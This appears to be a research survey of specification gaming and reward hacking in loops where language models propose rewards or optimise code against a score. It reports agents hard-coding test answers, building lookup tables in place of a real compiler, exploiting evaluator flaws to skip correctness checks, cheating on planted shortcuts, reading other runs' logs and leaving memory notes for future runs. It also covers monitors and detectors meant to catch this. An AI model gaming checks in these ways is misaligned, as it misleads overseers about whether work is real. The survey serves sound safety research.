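Economists do not expect contracts to cover everything, and the 2018 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* applies the same reasoning to reward functions. It notes that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they have more information. On this view, revising an objective is a normal part of specifying it.

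Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how revising the proxy can help. At each stage, the person builds the proxy from the attributes that would add the most utility per unit of resources. In the website example, revenue and engagement quality start low, so the first proxy consists of those two. Midway, all four attributes are equally worth increasing, so the person should stop the robot. If the robot had already gone past that point, the person could switch the proxy to diversity and well-being.

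Each step improves overall utility if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the robot can waste resources, it could damage an omitted attribute for almost no gain, and the safest choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately. The proof also assumes that the person knows which attributes matter most at each stage, so it does not apply if a language model has to guess them.

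*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for a proxy corrected with feedback does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. This holds even if the corrected proxy is still imperfect.

### Why the evidence has to be independent

The earlier calculation shows how much a second opinion can help. Suppose that the loop now averages four judgements of each of the 16 candidates:

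| Judgements per candidate | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Four, with independent errors | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Four, all with the same error | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| One, with no error | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Four independent judgements recover more than half of the loss, although the winner's score goes down. If all four share the same error, they recover none of it. Judgements from one language model, or from several models with similar training, probably fall between these two cases.

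Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure in bits how much a proxy reveals about the true reward. If the agent learns about that reward only from a designer's message, revising the proxy cannot make it contain more information about the reward than the message does. The researchers argue that a highly capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective would need an impractically large amount of such information to avoid catastrophe. Their proof assumes, among other conditions, that pursuing an arbitrary objective leads to much worse outcomes than behaving randomly.

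The same bound helps explain what self-revision can achieve. A person who picks the best of 16 candidates provides at most 4 bits of information, so five rounds provide at most 20. The 1,400 comparisons in a full REvolve search, which allow ties, could provide up to about 2,200 bits, not counting the evaluators' comments. If a language model makes these choices instead, the designer provides none of this information. The model can still improve the objective by making better use of the original instructions and of what it learned about people in training, but repeating the process adds no information about this particular designer.

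### Treating a written reward as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as a clue to what the designer wants. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. If the true reward is r*, the probability that the designer would write the reward r̃ is roughly:

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β × J*(r̃))

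J*(r̃) is the return, under the true reward r*, of the policy that r̃ produces in the designer's test environment. The number β represents how reliably the designer chooses good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer tests the cube reward on an otherwise empty table. The designer might not care about wine glasses, or might strongly want the arm not to break them, and the chosen reward is equally consistent with both. Inverse reward design keeps both possibilities open, so an arm that later encounters glasses can plan to avoid them. An arm that optimizes the reward as written would treat the glasses as irrelevant.

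This also suggests that a loop should not treat its own unchecked edits as new evidence of what the designer wants. A designer who watches the arm and then rewrites the reward provides such evidence, but a language model's unchecked rewrite is only a guess based on existing evidence. Treating that guess as the designer's choice in the next round would count the same evidence twice and make the loop's estimate of the designer's intent overconfident.

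### What separates correction from drift

The theory suggests that revision is more likely to correct an objective than to cause drift when:

- Each round brings new evidence about the intended objective from outside the loop.
- The errors in that evidence differ from those in earlier judgements.
- The evidence covers attributes that the current objective omits, and behaviour that the usual judge cannot see.
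- The loop updates the objective before the inner loop has optimised the old one too far.
- The loop compares designs from different rounds on a common measure.

These conditions are not all strictly necessary. A language model might guess a missing objective correctly without any new evidence, for instance. The support for the individual claims also varies:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Nearly every proxy is hackable when policies can mix actions freely | Proved for worlds with finitely many states and actions |
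| Optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm | Proved under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two conditions |
| Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of optimisation | Proved for training with a KL penalty, but existing reward models appear to have light tails |
| Penalties can favour violations that are harder to detect | Derived from a mathematical model |
| Self-grading loops accept changes that do not help | Measured in Park and Choi's pilot |
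| Feedback in the prompt can cause gaming without training | Measured in experiments with language models |
| Updating a proxy can guarantee improvement | Proved for an efficient robot and a person who knows what matters |
| Self-revised objectives drift further over long runs | Conjectured |

The theorems show that optimising an imperfect objective can be dangerous, but not whether a language model's edits will tend to move the objective towards the designer's intent or away from it. The edits could bring it closer, because the model has learned a lot about what people usually want. However, if the proposer and the judge both tend to miss the same error, it could remain after every round.

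## Specification gaming by agents that improve a score in a loop

Much of the recent evidence on gaming comes from loops in which agents write ordinary software instead of rewards. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) changes some code, runs a scoring script and keeps the change if the score improves. It can repeat this for hours unsupervised. A 2026 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the pattern under the name autoresearch.

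The evidence is relevant to reward proposal because the models are similar and both kinds of system keep whatever scores best. But a coding agent is not supposed to be able to change the score, so it can game a fixed objective but cannot drift by rewriting it. It also writes the thing that is scored, whereas a model that proposes rewards affects behaviour only through training. Gaming may therefore be easier for a coding agent than in a system like Eureka, because the agent can add an exploit in a single edit.

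### Ten times better, with the answers written in

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on a real app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. The agent had to write a program that takes a noisy speech-recognition transcript, detects which verses the person recited, splits the transcript by verse, and rejects any recording that is not a recitation. The score added up the errors on these three tasks, so lower was better. An empty program that rejected everything scored 2.0.

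The researchers gave the same instructions to two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent ran three times, for up to 30 experiments or one hour per run.

| Run | Final error | Experiments | Verse identifiers in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
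| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude 0.078, so on the score alone Codex did about ten times better. Much of the difference arose because Codex had written answers to particular recordings into its code. One program contained a rule that matched a single garbled transcript and returned the right verse. Every verse has a six-digit identifier, and the last column shows how many different ones the researchers found in each final program.

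Two of the Codex runs scored better than the answer key. The key scored about 0.008 because the labels on two recordings were inconsistent, and these runs resolved the inconsistencies in a way that the script happened to score more favorably.

All six runs found the same general method, which was to standardise the spelling, use short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then align the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, about where the Claude runs stopped, Codex's error was between 0.026 and 0.044. Codex was already ahead, but by less than a factor of ten. The rest of its lead came from later experiments, which added special cases for the remaining failures.

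The set-up made this easy because the script scored the agents on the same 258 recordings they could work on, and its failure report printed the correct verses whenever the program got one wrong. Nothing in the instructions forbade copying them. There was a rule to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions, but it never applied because a memorised answer lowers the error.

Three runs of one version on one task do not show a lasting difference between the two products, and Askarbekuly and colleagues do not claim one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that both Codex and Claude Code gamed programming tasks outright, though its benchmark offered more ways to do so, including editing the test files.

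### What happened after four changes

For a second study, the researchers changed four things at once:

- They set aside 107 recordings as a held-out test and let the loop use only the other 151.
- They removed the correct verses from the failure report.
- They told both agents about the held-out test and warned them that memorised answers would not carry over.
- They ran each attempt in a fresh copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

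None of the new programs contained a hard-coded verse identifier. The average errors were:

| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings the loop could use | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Held-out test, detection and splitting | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Held-out test, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |

On detection and splitting, Codex's method transferred better, and its three runs were nearly identical. The researchers had expected its solutions to transfer badly. Although Codex memorised answers in the first study, it had evidently also found a good general method.

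Codex did worse on the full score because of one recording. The held-out test contained only two recordings that were not recitations, and one Codex program accepted one of them instead of rejecting it, which added 0.5 to its error. The researchers had predicted that Codex would lose more than Claude between the visible recordings and the held-out ones. It did, with an average loss of 0.231 compared with 0.052 for Claude, but most of that difference came from the same recording. Without the rejection error, Codex's average loss was about 0.064.

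Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of the four changes would need another experiment, even though their conclusion attributes the end of memorisation to the warning, which it calls "one paragraph of disclosure". The held-out test alone probably did little to change the agents' behaviour, because the loop still kept changes according to the visible score, and the test could influence an agent only if the agent knew about it. Removing the answers from the failure report could have worked without any warning, because it took away the easiest source of answers to copy.

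The fourth change followed some unplanned incidents. In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read the logs of the first study and the unfinished solution of a Claude run. Twice, Claude runs saved notes to the agent's long-term memory, addressed to "future runs". The researchers discarded and repeated the contaminated runs, and no later run picked up the notes.

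The loop still produced a useful program, which now runs in the app in place of a component that people had improved over several months. The new program's held-out error was 0.079, against 0.760 for the old component, but 0.5 of the old component's error again came from a single wrongly accepted recording. On detection and splitting alone, the errors were 0.079 and 0.26, so the new program is about three times better on those tasks. Both agents also pointed out a recording that seemed mislabeled and declined to fit it. The researchers checked and found that the label was wrong.

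### Passing the tests without building the program

Memorised verse identifiers are easy to count. Most programs that pass their tests and then fail in use are harder to classify. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a different group from the one behind EvoNav, measured the problem with two sets of tests. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which mostly checks one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, which the specification also requires. The measure is:

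gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one database task, for example, visible tests checked separately whether the program could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. Hidden tests combined all three in one query. A program that handled each feature in its own isolated code passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

The most blatant case came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. Codex wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search ranked programs by the visible tests, so it kept the table and discarded the real compiler. This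 is an unusually clear case of the selection effect described in the previous section.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with every model, but the gaps varied much more. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Extra search did not reliably close the gaps, and in several settings the worst ones widened.

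Adding visible tests that combined features also gave mixed results. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures were like the isolated database features, which they themselves say are not deliberate gaming. A program that fails this way may be unfinished, or the combined tests may be harder. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, but it does not identify the cause.

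The definition also covers failures that few people would call cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another compiler under human supervision, using a large public set of tests, and the compiler passed all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from faulty programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The public tests checked only that valid programs ran correctly, so they were an incomplete proxy, like the success test for the thrown package.

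### Exploits in the evaluator itself

Programs that game their tests still run them, but some searches have bypassed the evaluation entirely. Developers reported two well-known cases in 2025.

In February of that year, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Within days, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that part of the speedup was false (Import AI, 2025). Sakana then confirmed that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness" (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

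A search that rewards speed is likely to keep such a kernel, since a program that skips the work is very fast. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), includes kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter benchmark. KernelBench's developers, at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, found similar problems. Their *KernelBench v0.1* lists common patterns of gaming, such as calling ready-made operations instead of implementing a kernel.

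The false results also create work for later researchers. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and reviewed it for gaming. If it failed, they moved on to the next fastest.

The second case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs that search for mathematical objects. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and improved on the best known results for several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

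Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a verifier that checks a condition only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function f(x) = −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at every test point, although it is negative everywhere between them. A person would be unlikely to submit it, but a search that scores higher when values are negative could find something like it. They also mention that unreliable judgements from cheap language models can create loopholes. They recommend designing the evaluation carefully, but do not report how often the cheating occurred.

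Neither account reports how often gaming occurred, and both systems used models that are now old. Both accounts show that a search can find errors in evaluation code that its designers missed. A reward loop also relies on evaluation code, and a simulator's success test can easily contain a similar error.

### Speed-ups that vanish in real training

An isolated speed test can mislead even if its code has no errors, because a kernel may be tuned to one input size or break when other software depends on it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the SpecBench group, therefore put the optimised kernels into programs that train neural networks. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster in isolation but training did not speed up, or the kernel failed. On a second benchmark, which covered algorithms for problems such as scheduling, 46.8% of the optimisations improved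 the visible score without improving the hidden one.

The gap between the share of apparent improvements and the share of real ones grew with longer searches, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100 on the kernel tasks. The researchers also tried having the agent review its own search for signs of gaming whenever it reached a new best score. This reduced the rate of gaming from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks, but on the algorithm tasks the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

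### Agents that rewrite agents

If a loop improves the research agent itself, it might be expected to produce an agent that is better at gaming. In Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the opposite happened. Their system, AIDE², has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code for a task, such as training a model, and sees a visible score. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution.
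2. The system scores that solution on held-out data that the research agent never sees, and averages the results over many tasks.
3. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps the new version only if its average held-out score is the best so far.

The language model inside the research agent and the budget for each task stayed the same. The outer loop could change only the surrounding code, including how the agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits. In eight days it produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

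Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions for gaming on kernels, a type of task not used in the selection. There were 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. A combination counted as gaming if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but kept less than half of that speed-up in training, or if the kernel crashed during training.

| Agent | Combinations that counted as gaming |
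|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Version 85 (final) | 32% |
| Agent designed by people | 39% |

The human-designed agent is a product that the same company, Weco AI, had developed over two years.

A plausible reason for the fall is that the two scores are separate. Suppose that one version of the research agent memorises the visible data and another finds a general solution. They may score equally well on the visible data, but the outer loop selects only on the held-out data, where the general solution does better. Over many rewrites, this should favour agents whose visible improvements are real. In Eureka, by contrast, the proposer sees the same score that the loop selects on.

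But the experiment does not establish this cause, because the researchers did not test an outer loop that selected on the visible score, and they do not know which rewrites made the difference. A much simpler possible cause is a fixed instruction that Version 85 adds to every prompt that asks for code. The instruction mentions the hidden scoring and asks for robust, general solutions, which is close to what Askarbekuly and colleagues told their agents. Version 85 also searches more varied strategies and gives the model much shorter prompts. Another new feature, a rule against choosing a lucky high score, can't be the cause, because it never changed which solution the agent submitted.

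The percentages also correspond to small counts, about 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations, so the final version beat the human-designed agent by only three, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is more convincing, but it comes from a single lineage. The rate is also a share of all 38 combinations, so it would fall if an agent sped up fewer kernels.

The two scores were also not fully separate. One task's hidden scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and version 85 included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it seems to mean that an agent's own code could affect the hidden scoring, which is the access an agent would need to game it.

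### Planted opportunities to cheat

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when they have an opportunity to cheat, whereas the studies discussed so far examined what agents produced. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, contains a clue that leads to a shortcut, and defines which action counts as cheating. In one task, the agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image file's metadata mentions another file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is allowed, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

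In most of the ten categories, either a language model reads the record of the whole task or software checks logged events to decide whether the agent cheated. One category instead measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinions. The overall score is the average of the ten category scores. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%.

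These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Adding the words "Don't cheat!" to the prompt changed the average scores as follows:

| Agent | Original prompt | With "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% |

The cheating rate also depended on the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its maker's agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

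Several CheatBench tasks could not be completed honestly. The checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejected the true number of pieces, and a drawing competition ranked every valid entry sixth. The agents did not know this, so their choice to cheat is still informative. But the cheating rates come from agents that kept failing, and may be higher than on tasks that an honest agent can complete. CheatBench also does not repeatedly select the best-scoring attempt, so it measures a tendency to cheat that such a loop could amplify, not the loop's result.

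Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, but on a matched set of CheatBench tasks, newer models cheated more than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the older models found fewer of the clues. These results can both be true, because a weak model may have a large gap without cheating if it leaves a program half-finished, and a strong model is better at finding shortcuts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes the evidence about stronger models as mixed.

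### Why the rates cannot be compared

The studies use the same words for quite different things:

| Study | What counted as gaming | How the researchers detected it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askarbekuly and colleagues | Verse identifiers written into the final program | Automatic count | 19 to 41 per Codex run, none for Claude |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Hidden tests | Gaps of up to 100 points |
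| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Kernels faster in isolation with no gain in training | Training programs | 73.8% |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Kernels that lost over half their speed-up in training, or crashed | Training programs | 32% to 55% |
| Phan and colleagues | Attempts to use a planted shortcut | Language-model judge or event log | 11.2% to 77.9% |

The compiler made from stored outputs would count as gaming under almost any definition. The database program with isolated features has a large gap on SpecBench, but it contains no memorised answers and its author used no forbidden file. Under CheatBench's definition, an agent that opens an answer file has cheated, even if it then solves the task honestly and its program passes every hidden test.

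Detection methods also differ in what they miss. On EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well on clear cases, and hidden tests added little. On SpecBench, however, hidden tests are essential because most of the failing programs contain nothing that looks like cheating.

Even the two kernel studies, which come from the same company and use the same benchmark, are not comparable. A kernel that is three times as fast in isolation and makes training 1.2 times as fast would be a real improvement by the earlier study's definition, because training sped up, but gaming by Srikanth and colleagues' definition, because most of the speed-up disappeared. A kernel that is 1.01 times as fast in isolation and makes no difference to training would be classified the opposite way. The studies also used different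 models, and the searches ran for 100 steps in one and 20 in the other. The drop from 73.8% in the earlier study to 32% for the final AIDE² agent therefore doesn't measure progress.

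## Checks on proposed rewards and what they achieve

A designer can try to catch a bad reward when the language model writes it, while a policy trains on it, or when the resulting behaviour is scored. Researchers have tested checks at each stage, though mostly on chatbots or single tasks. These tests give better evidence of what a check can catch than of how far to trust an automated reward-design loop that uses it.

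### Asking the proposer for safety terms

The easiest check to add is an extra instruction in the prompt. *DrEureka* (2024) adapts Eureka for robots that have to work outside the simulator. A policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the robot's motors or moving unnaturally. This pushes Eureka towards rewards that lack safety terms such as a penalty on torque, the motors' turning force.

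A designer could add a torque penalty to the winning reward afterwards, but would have to set its weight without knowing how the penalty interacts with the other terms. If the penalty is too large, the robot may barely move. *DrEureka* instead adds a safety request to the task description, asking the model for terms that cover stability, smoothness and other qualities the task needs. This is meant to get the model to balance these terms against the rest from the start.

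This takes almost no effort, but it changes only what the model writes. If the search still ranks candidates by their simulated performance, a reward with a negligible torque penalty can outrank one with a substantial penalty and become the starting point for the next round. Adding a torque limit to the selection score F as well would be safer.

Rules against gaming have a similar weakness. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examines searches in which language models write programs and the highest-scoring one is kept. In one task, the specification banned hard-coding certain settings. The winning program complied by reading the setting at run time, but then used its value to choose between special cases.

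The paper concludes that such rules do not help, which seems too strong as a general claim because adding "Don't cheat!" to CheatBench's prompts made agents cheat less. But CheatBench did not repeatedly select the highest scorer. A rule may work well on a single attempt and still fail in a search that keeps any loophole the rule allows.

### Reading the code and deleting terms

A person can read a reward written as code and delete a term, which is much harder with a reward stored in a neural network. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested how useful readable strategies are, using instructions for a chatbot.

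They raised a language model's score on a flawed measure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's internal weights. The other was GEPA, a program in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the first model's instructions and keeps versions that score better. They used three tasks:

- Multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint at a wrong answer. The score rewarded following the hint.
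- Conversations about delusional ideas. The score rewarded agreement if the user seemed to trust AI.
- A word puzzle in which the model had to criticise its own answer. Honest criticism could persuade the grader to mark the answer down.

Another language model, the monitor, then looked for the strategy in either GEPA's instructions or the written reasoning of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Among models that gamed the score often, the monitor found the strategy more reliably in the instructions. The difference was largest on the word puzzle, where, at similar rates of gaming, it found the strategy in 93% of cases from the instructions and 1% from the reasoning.

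The 93% comes from runs in which the researchers told GEPA to look for exploits. Without that request, only one run on the puzzle gamed the score that often, and the monitor caught 32% of its cases. The researchers also chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the comparison favours reading the instructions.

The monitor rarely raised false alarms on two of the tasks. Among instructions that caused little gaming, it flagged 2 of 47 for the delusional ideas and 2 of 39 for the puzzle. It flagged 30 of 56 for the multiple-choice questions, but most of those 30 did tell the model to follow the hint, which the model had not done reliably.

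Deleting the bad instructions worked best when the editor, another language model, knew what to look for:

| Word puzzle | Rate of gaming | True quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 47% | 0.39 |
| Editor told which trick to remove | 25% | 0.49 |
| Editor told to remove any exploit | 43% | 0.41 |

The less informed editor left in "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general request worked about as well as the specific one. Sometimes the edited text still encouraged gaming indirectly. One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which alone made it copy the script's answer more often.

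These findings apply only partly to reward code. An instruction describes behaviour, while a reward function specifies what earns reward, and the behaviour emerges later in training. A careful reader can see what a term measures. In the package task, for example, the "contact" term depends on distance, not force.

But reading the cube reward's code is not enough to predict that the arm will hover, because that also depends on settings outside the code, such as the discount factor. Omissions, such as the missing penalty for slamming the cube, are also hard to spot because nothing in the code points to them.

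Deleting a term is also riskier. Removing the closeness term would stop the arm from hovering but might leave it with no guidance towards the cube, and the designer would have to train a new policy to find out.

The designer can fill some of this gap before training with a short calculation of the total reward for finishing promptly, for hovering and for doing nothing. The calculation needs to include the failures the designer fears, because the earlier check compared only an expert policy with a random one and caught nothing.

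### Testing rewards during training

A reward that helps a beginner can hold back a more skilled policy. Paying for closeness brings the arm to the cube, but the same payment later makes hovering attractive. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, therefore compare candidate rewards partway through training:

1. Pause training at a few checkpoints. At each one, copy the whole learner once for every candidate reward.
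2. Train each copy briefly on its own reward.
3. Score all the copies with the same measure of success and record the winner. Repeat the test, and trust it only if the same reward wins at least 75% of the time by a clear margin.
4. If one reward wins at every trustworthy checkpoint, use it throughout. If an early winner gives way to a stable later one, start with the first and switch. If the results are unclear, do not switch.

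The copies start from the same policy, so luck in earlier training cannot favour one reward. The number of extra training updates is the number of checkpoints times the number of rewards times the updates per test. With four checkpoints, three rewards and 200 updates per test, this is 2,400 extra updates, not counting repeats.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm opened a cabinet, and the researchers supplied three hand-made rewards. After 500 updates, no test could reliably identify the best one. After 1,000 updates, tests lasting 200 or 400 updates could, which supports the idea that early comparisons mislead.

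After 1,500 updates, one reward reliably ranked first in the two shortest tests and another in the longest. After 2,000, none of the tests met the standard. The ranking evidently depends on both the length of the test and the policy's skill.

The researchers then compared several ways of using the rewards, with eight seeds each:

| Training | Peak success score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
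| Task reward, plus extra training equal to the cost of the tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Guiding reward for 50 updates, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Guiding reward for 100 updates, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Switching after 50 updates gave the best scores both at peak and at the end of training. But its lead in peak score over using the task reward throughout could easily be chance (p = 0.305), and extra training closed most of that gap. Its lead at the end of training is more interesting, although every method had lost much of its peak performance by then.

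The result also seems fragile. In a separate comparison of switching methods, which also used eight seeds, a switch at 50 updates reached a peak of only 0.18. Because 50 updates is long before the tests could distinguish the rewards, the benefit may have little to do with the tests. Three automatic selectors that switched rewards in response to recent results scored between 0.05 and 0.11, worse than never switching.

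Wu and colleagues also tried two sets of rewards written by a language model. Switching after 50 updates raised the average peak from 0.145 to 0.207 with one set and from 0.211 to 0.639 with the other. They limit the method to small sets and do not recommend a single schedule for all of them. With three or five candidates, the test always identified the best reward for the cabinet, but with ten it did so only half the time. The method made no visible difference on a ball-balancing task, where every policy reached the maximum score, or on a cube-stacking task, where nearly every attempt failed.

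RHYVE is mainly a way to train better policies, not to prevent gaming. It ranks the copies by a measure of success, so if that measure gives a thrown package a full score, a reward for throwing can win. It could help indirectly by showing when a guiding term is no longer needed, so the designer can remove the term before the policy learns to exploit it.

### Detecting gamed episodes

Other checks look at behaviour instead of the reward. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six automatic detectors. One raises an alarm when the ratio between the reward and a separate measure of the true objective moves away from its usual value. Another checks whether the two have stopped rising and falling together. The other four look for unusual sequences of actions, abnormal reward patterns, implausible scores and interference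 with the reward code.

Tests of the reward-gaming detectors covered five training algorithms and 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged 21.3% of them to be gamed. The detectors caught 81.7% of the gamed episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These rates imply about 375 correct alarms, 84 missed cases and 103 false alarms, so roughly 6% of the episodes that were not gamed triggered an alarm. The detectors added less than 5% to the computation required.

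If gaming were rare, a much larger share of the same detectors' alarms would be false. With only 200 gamed episodes in 10,000 and the same error rates, the detectors would catch about 163 of the gamed episodes and raise about 600 false alarms, so nearly four in five alarms would be wrong.

A deeper problem is that the two detectors that contributed most need a measure of the true objective. If a designer had a reliable measure that was practical to use on every candidate, they could use it as F. The detector for unusual actions does not need such a measure, but unusual behaviour is not always bad. It could flag a robot that has found a better way to walk and miss one whose bad behaviour was already present in the "normal" episodes.

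Shihab and colleagues also combined several remedies, including rebalanced rewards and limits on behaviour. Together these reduced gaming by 54.6% but also lowered performance by 9.1%. The researchers expect worse trade-offs outside simulation, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors.

### Attacking the evaluator on purpose

Detectors can only catch a flaw after a policy has found it. A designer can look for flaws earlier with a stress test, which means giving the evaluator behaviour that should score badly and checking that it does. The hand-written humanoid policies described earlier were such a test, and they exposed the fault in HumanoidBench's walking reward. An evaluator that passes may still fail against an attack the designer didn't think of.

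*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attacks. It studies chatbots whose reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences. One language model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. A second network, the Auditor, learns to use the reward model's internal activity to tell these answers from good ones. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so each has to keep adapting to the other.

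The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it while training a new chatbot:

R_gated = R × A^γ

R is the ordinary reward, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and γ sets how strict the system is. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer scored 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one scored 0.21 keeps about 4%.

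The results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, were:

| Behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With the Auditor | False alarms | Missed exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Gaming programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

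The Auditor did not make the chatbot less capable. The chatbot solved 38.4% of tasks on held-out programming tests with the Auditor, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's examples instead of using the Auditor reduced gaming of the programming tests only to 32.3%.

Even with the Auditor, that gaming was almost five times as common after training as before, although the Auditor missed only about 5% of the exploits in its test. This may be because training reinforces the exploits the Auditor misses. The Auditor also did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of gaming. When the researchers trained it on programming and tested it on another behaviour, or the reverse, it scored between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

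Beigi and colleagues' detection method does not apply directly to a reward written in Python, because the code has no internal activity for an Auditor to analyze. The method might work on a vision-language model that judges recordings if the designer can access the model's internals, but Beigi and colleagues did not test this.

The idea of an attacker is easier to reuse. Training a policy to maximise each reward R already tests whether R can be gamed, but most loops never deliberately test F this way. If F gives enough guidance to learn from, the designer could train one policy directly on F and watch how it behaves.

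### A procedure for designers

The evidence supports the following steps, although parts of them rest on argument alone.

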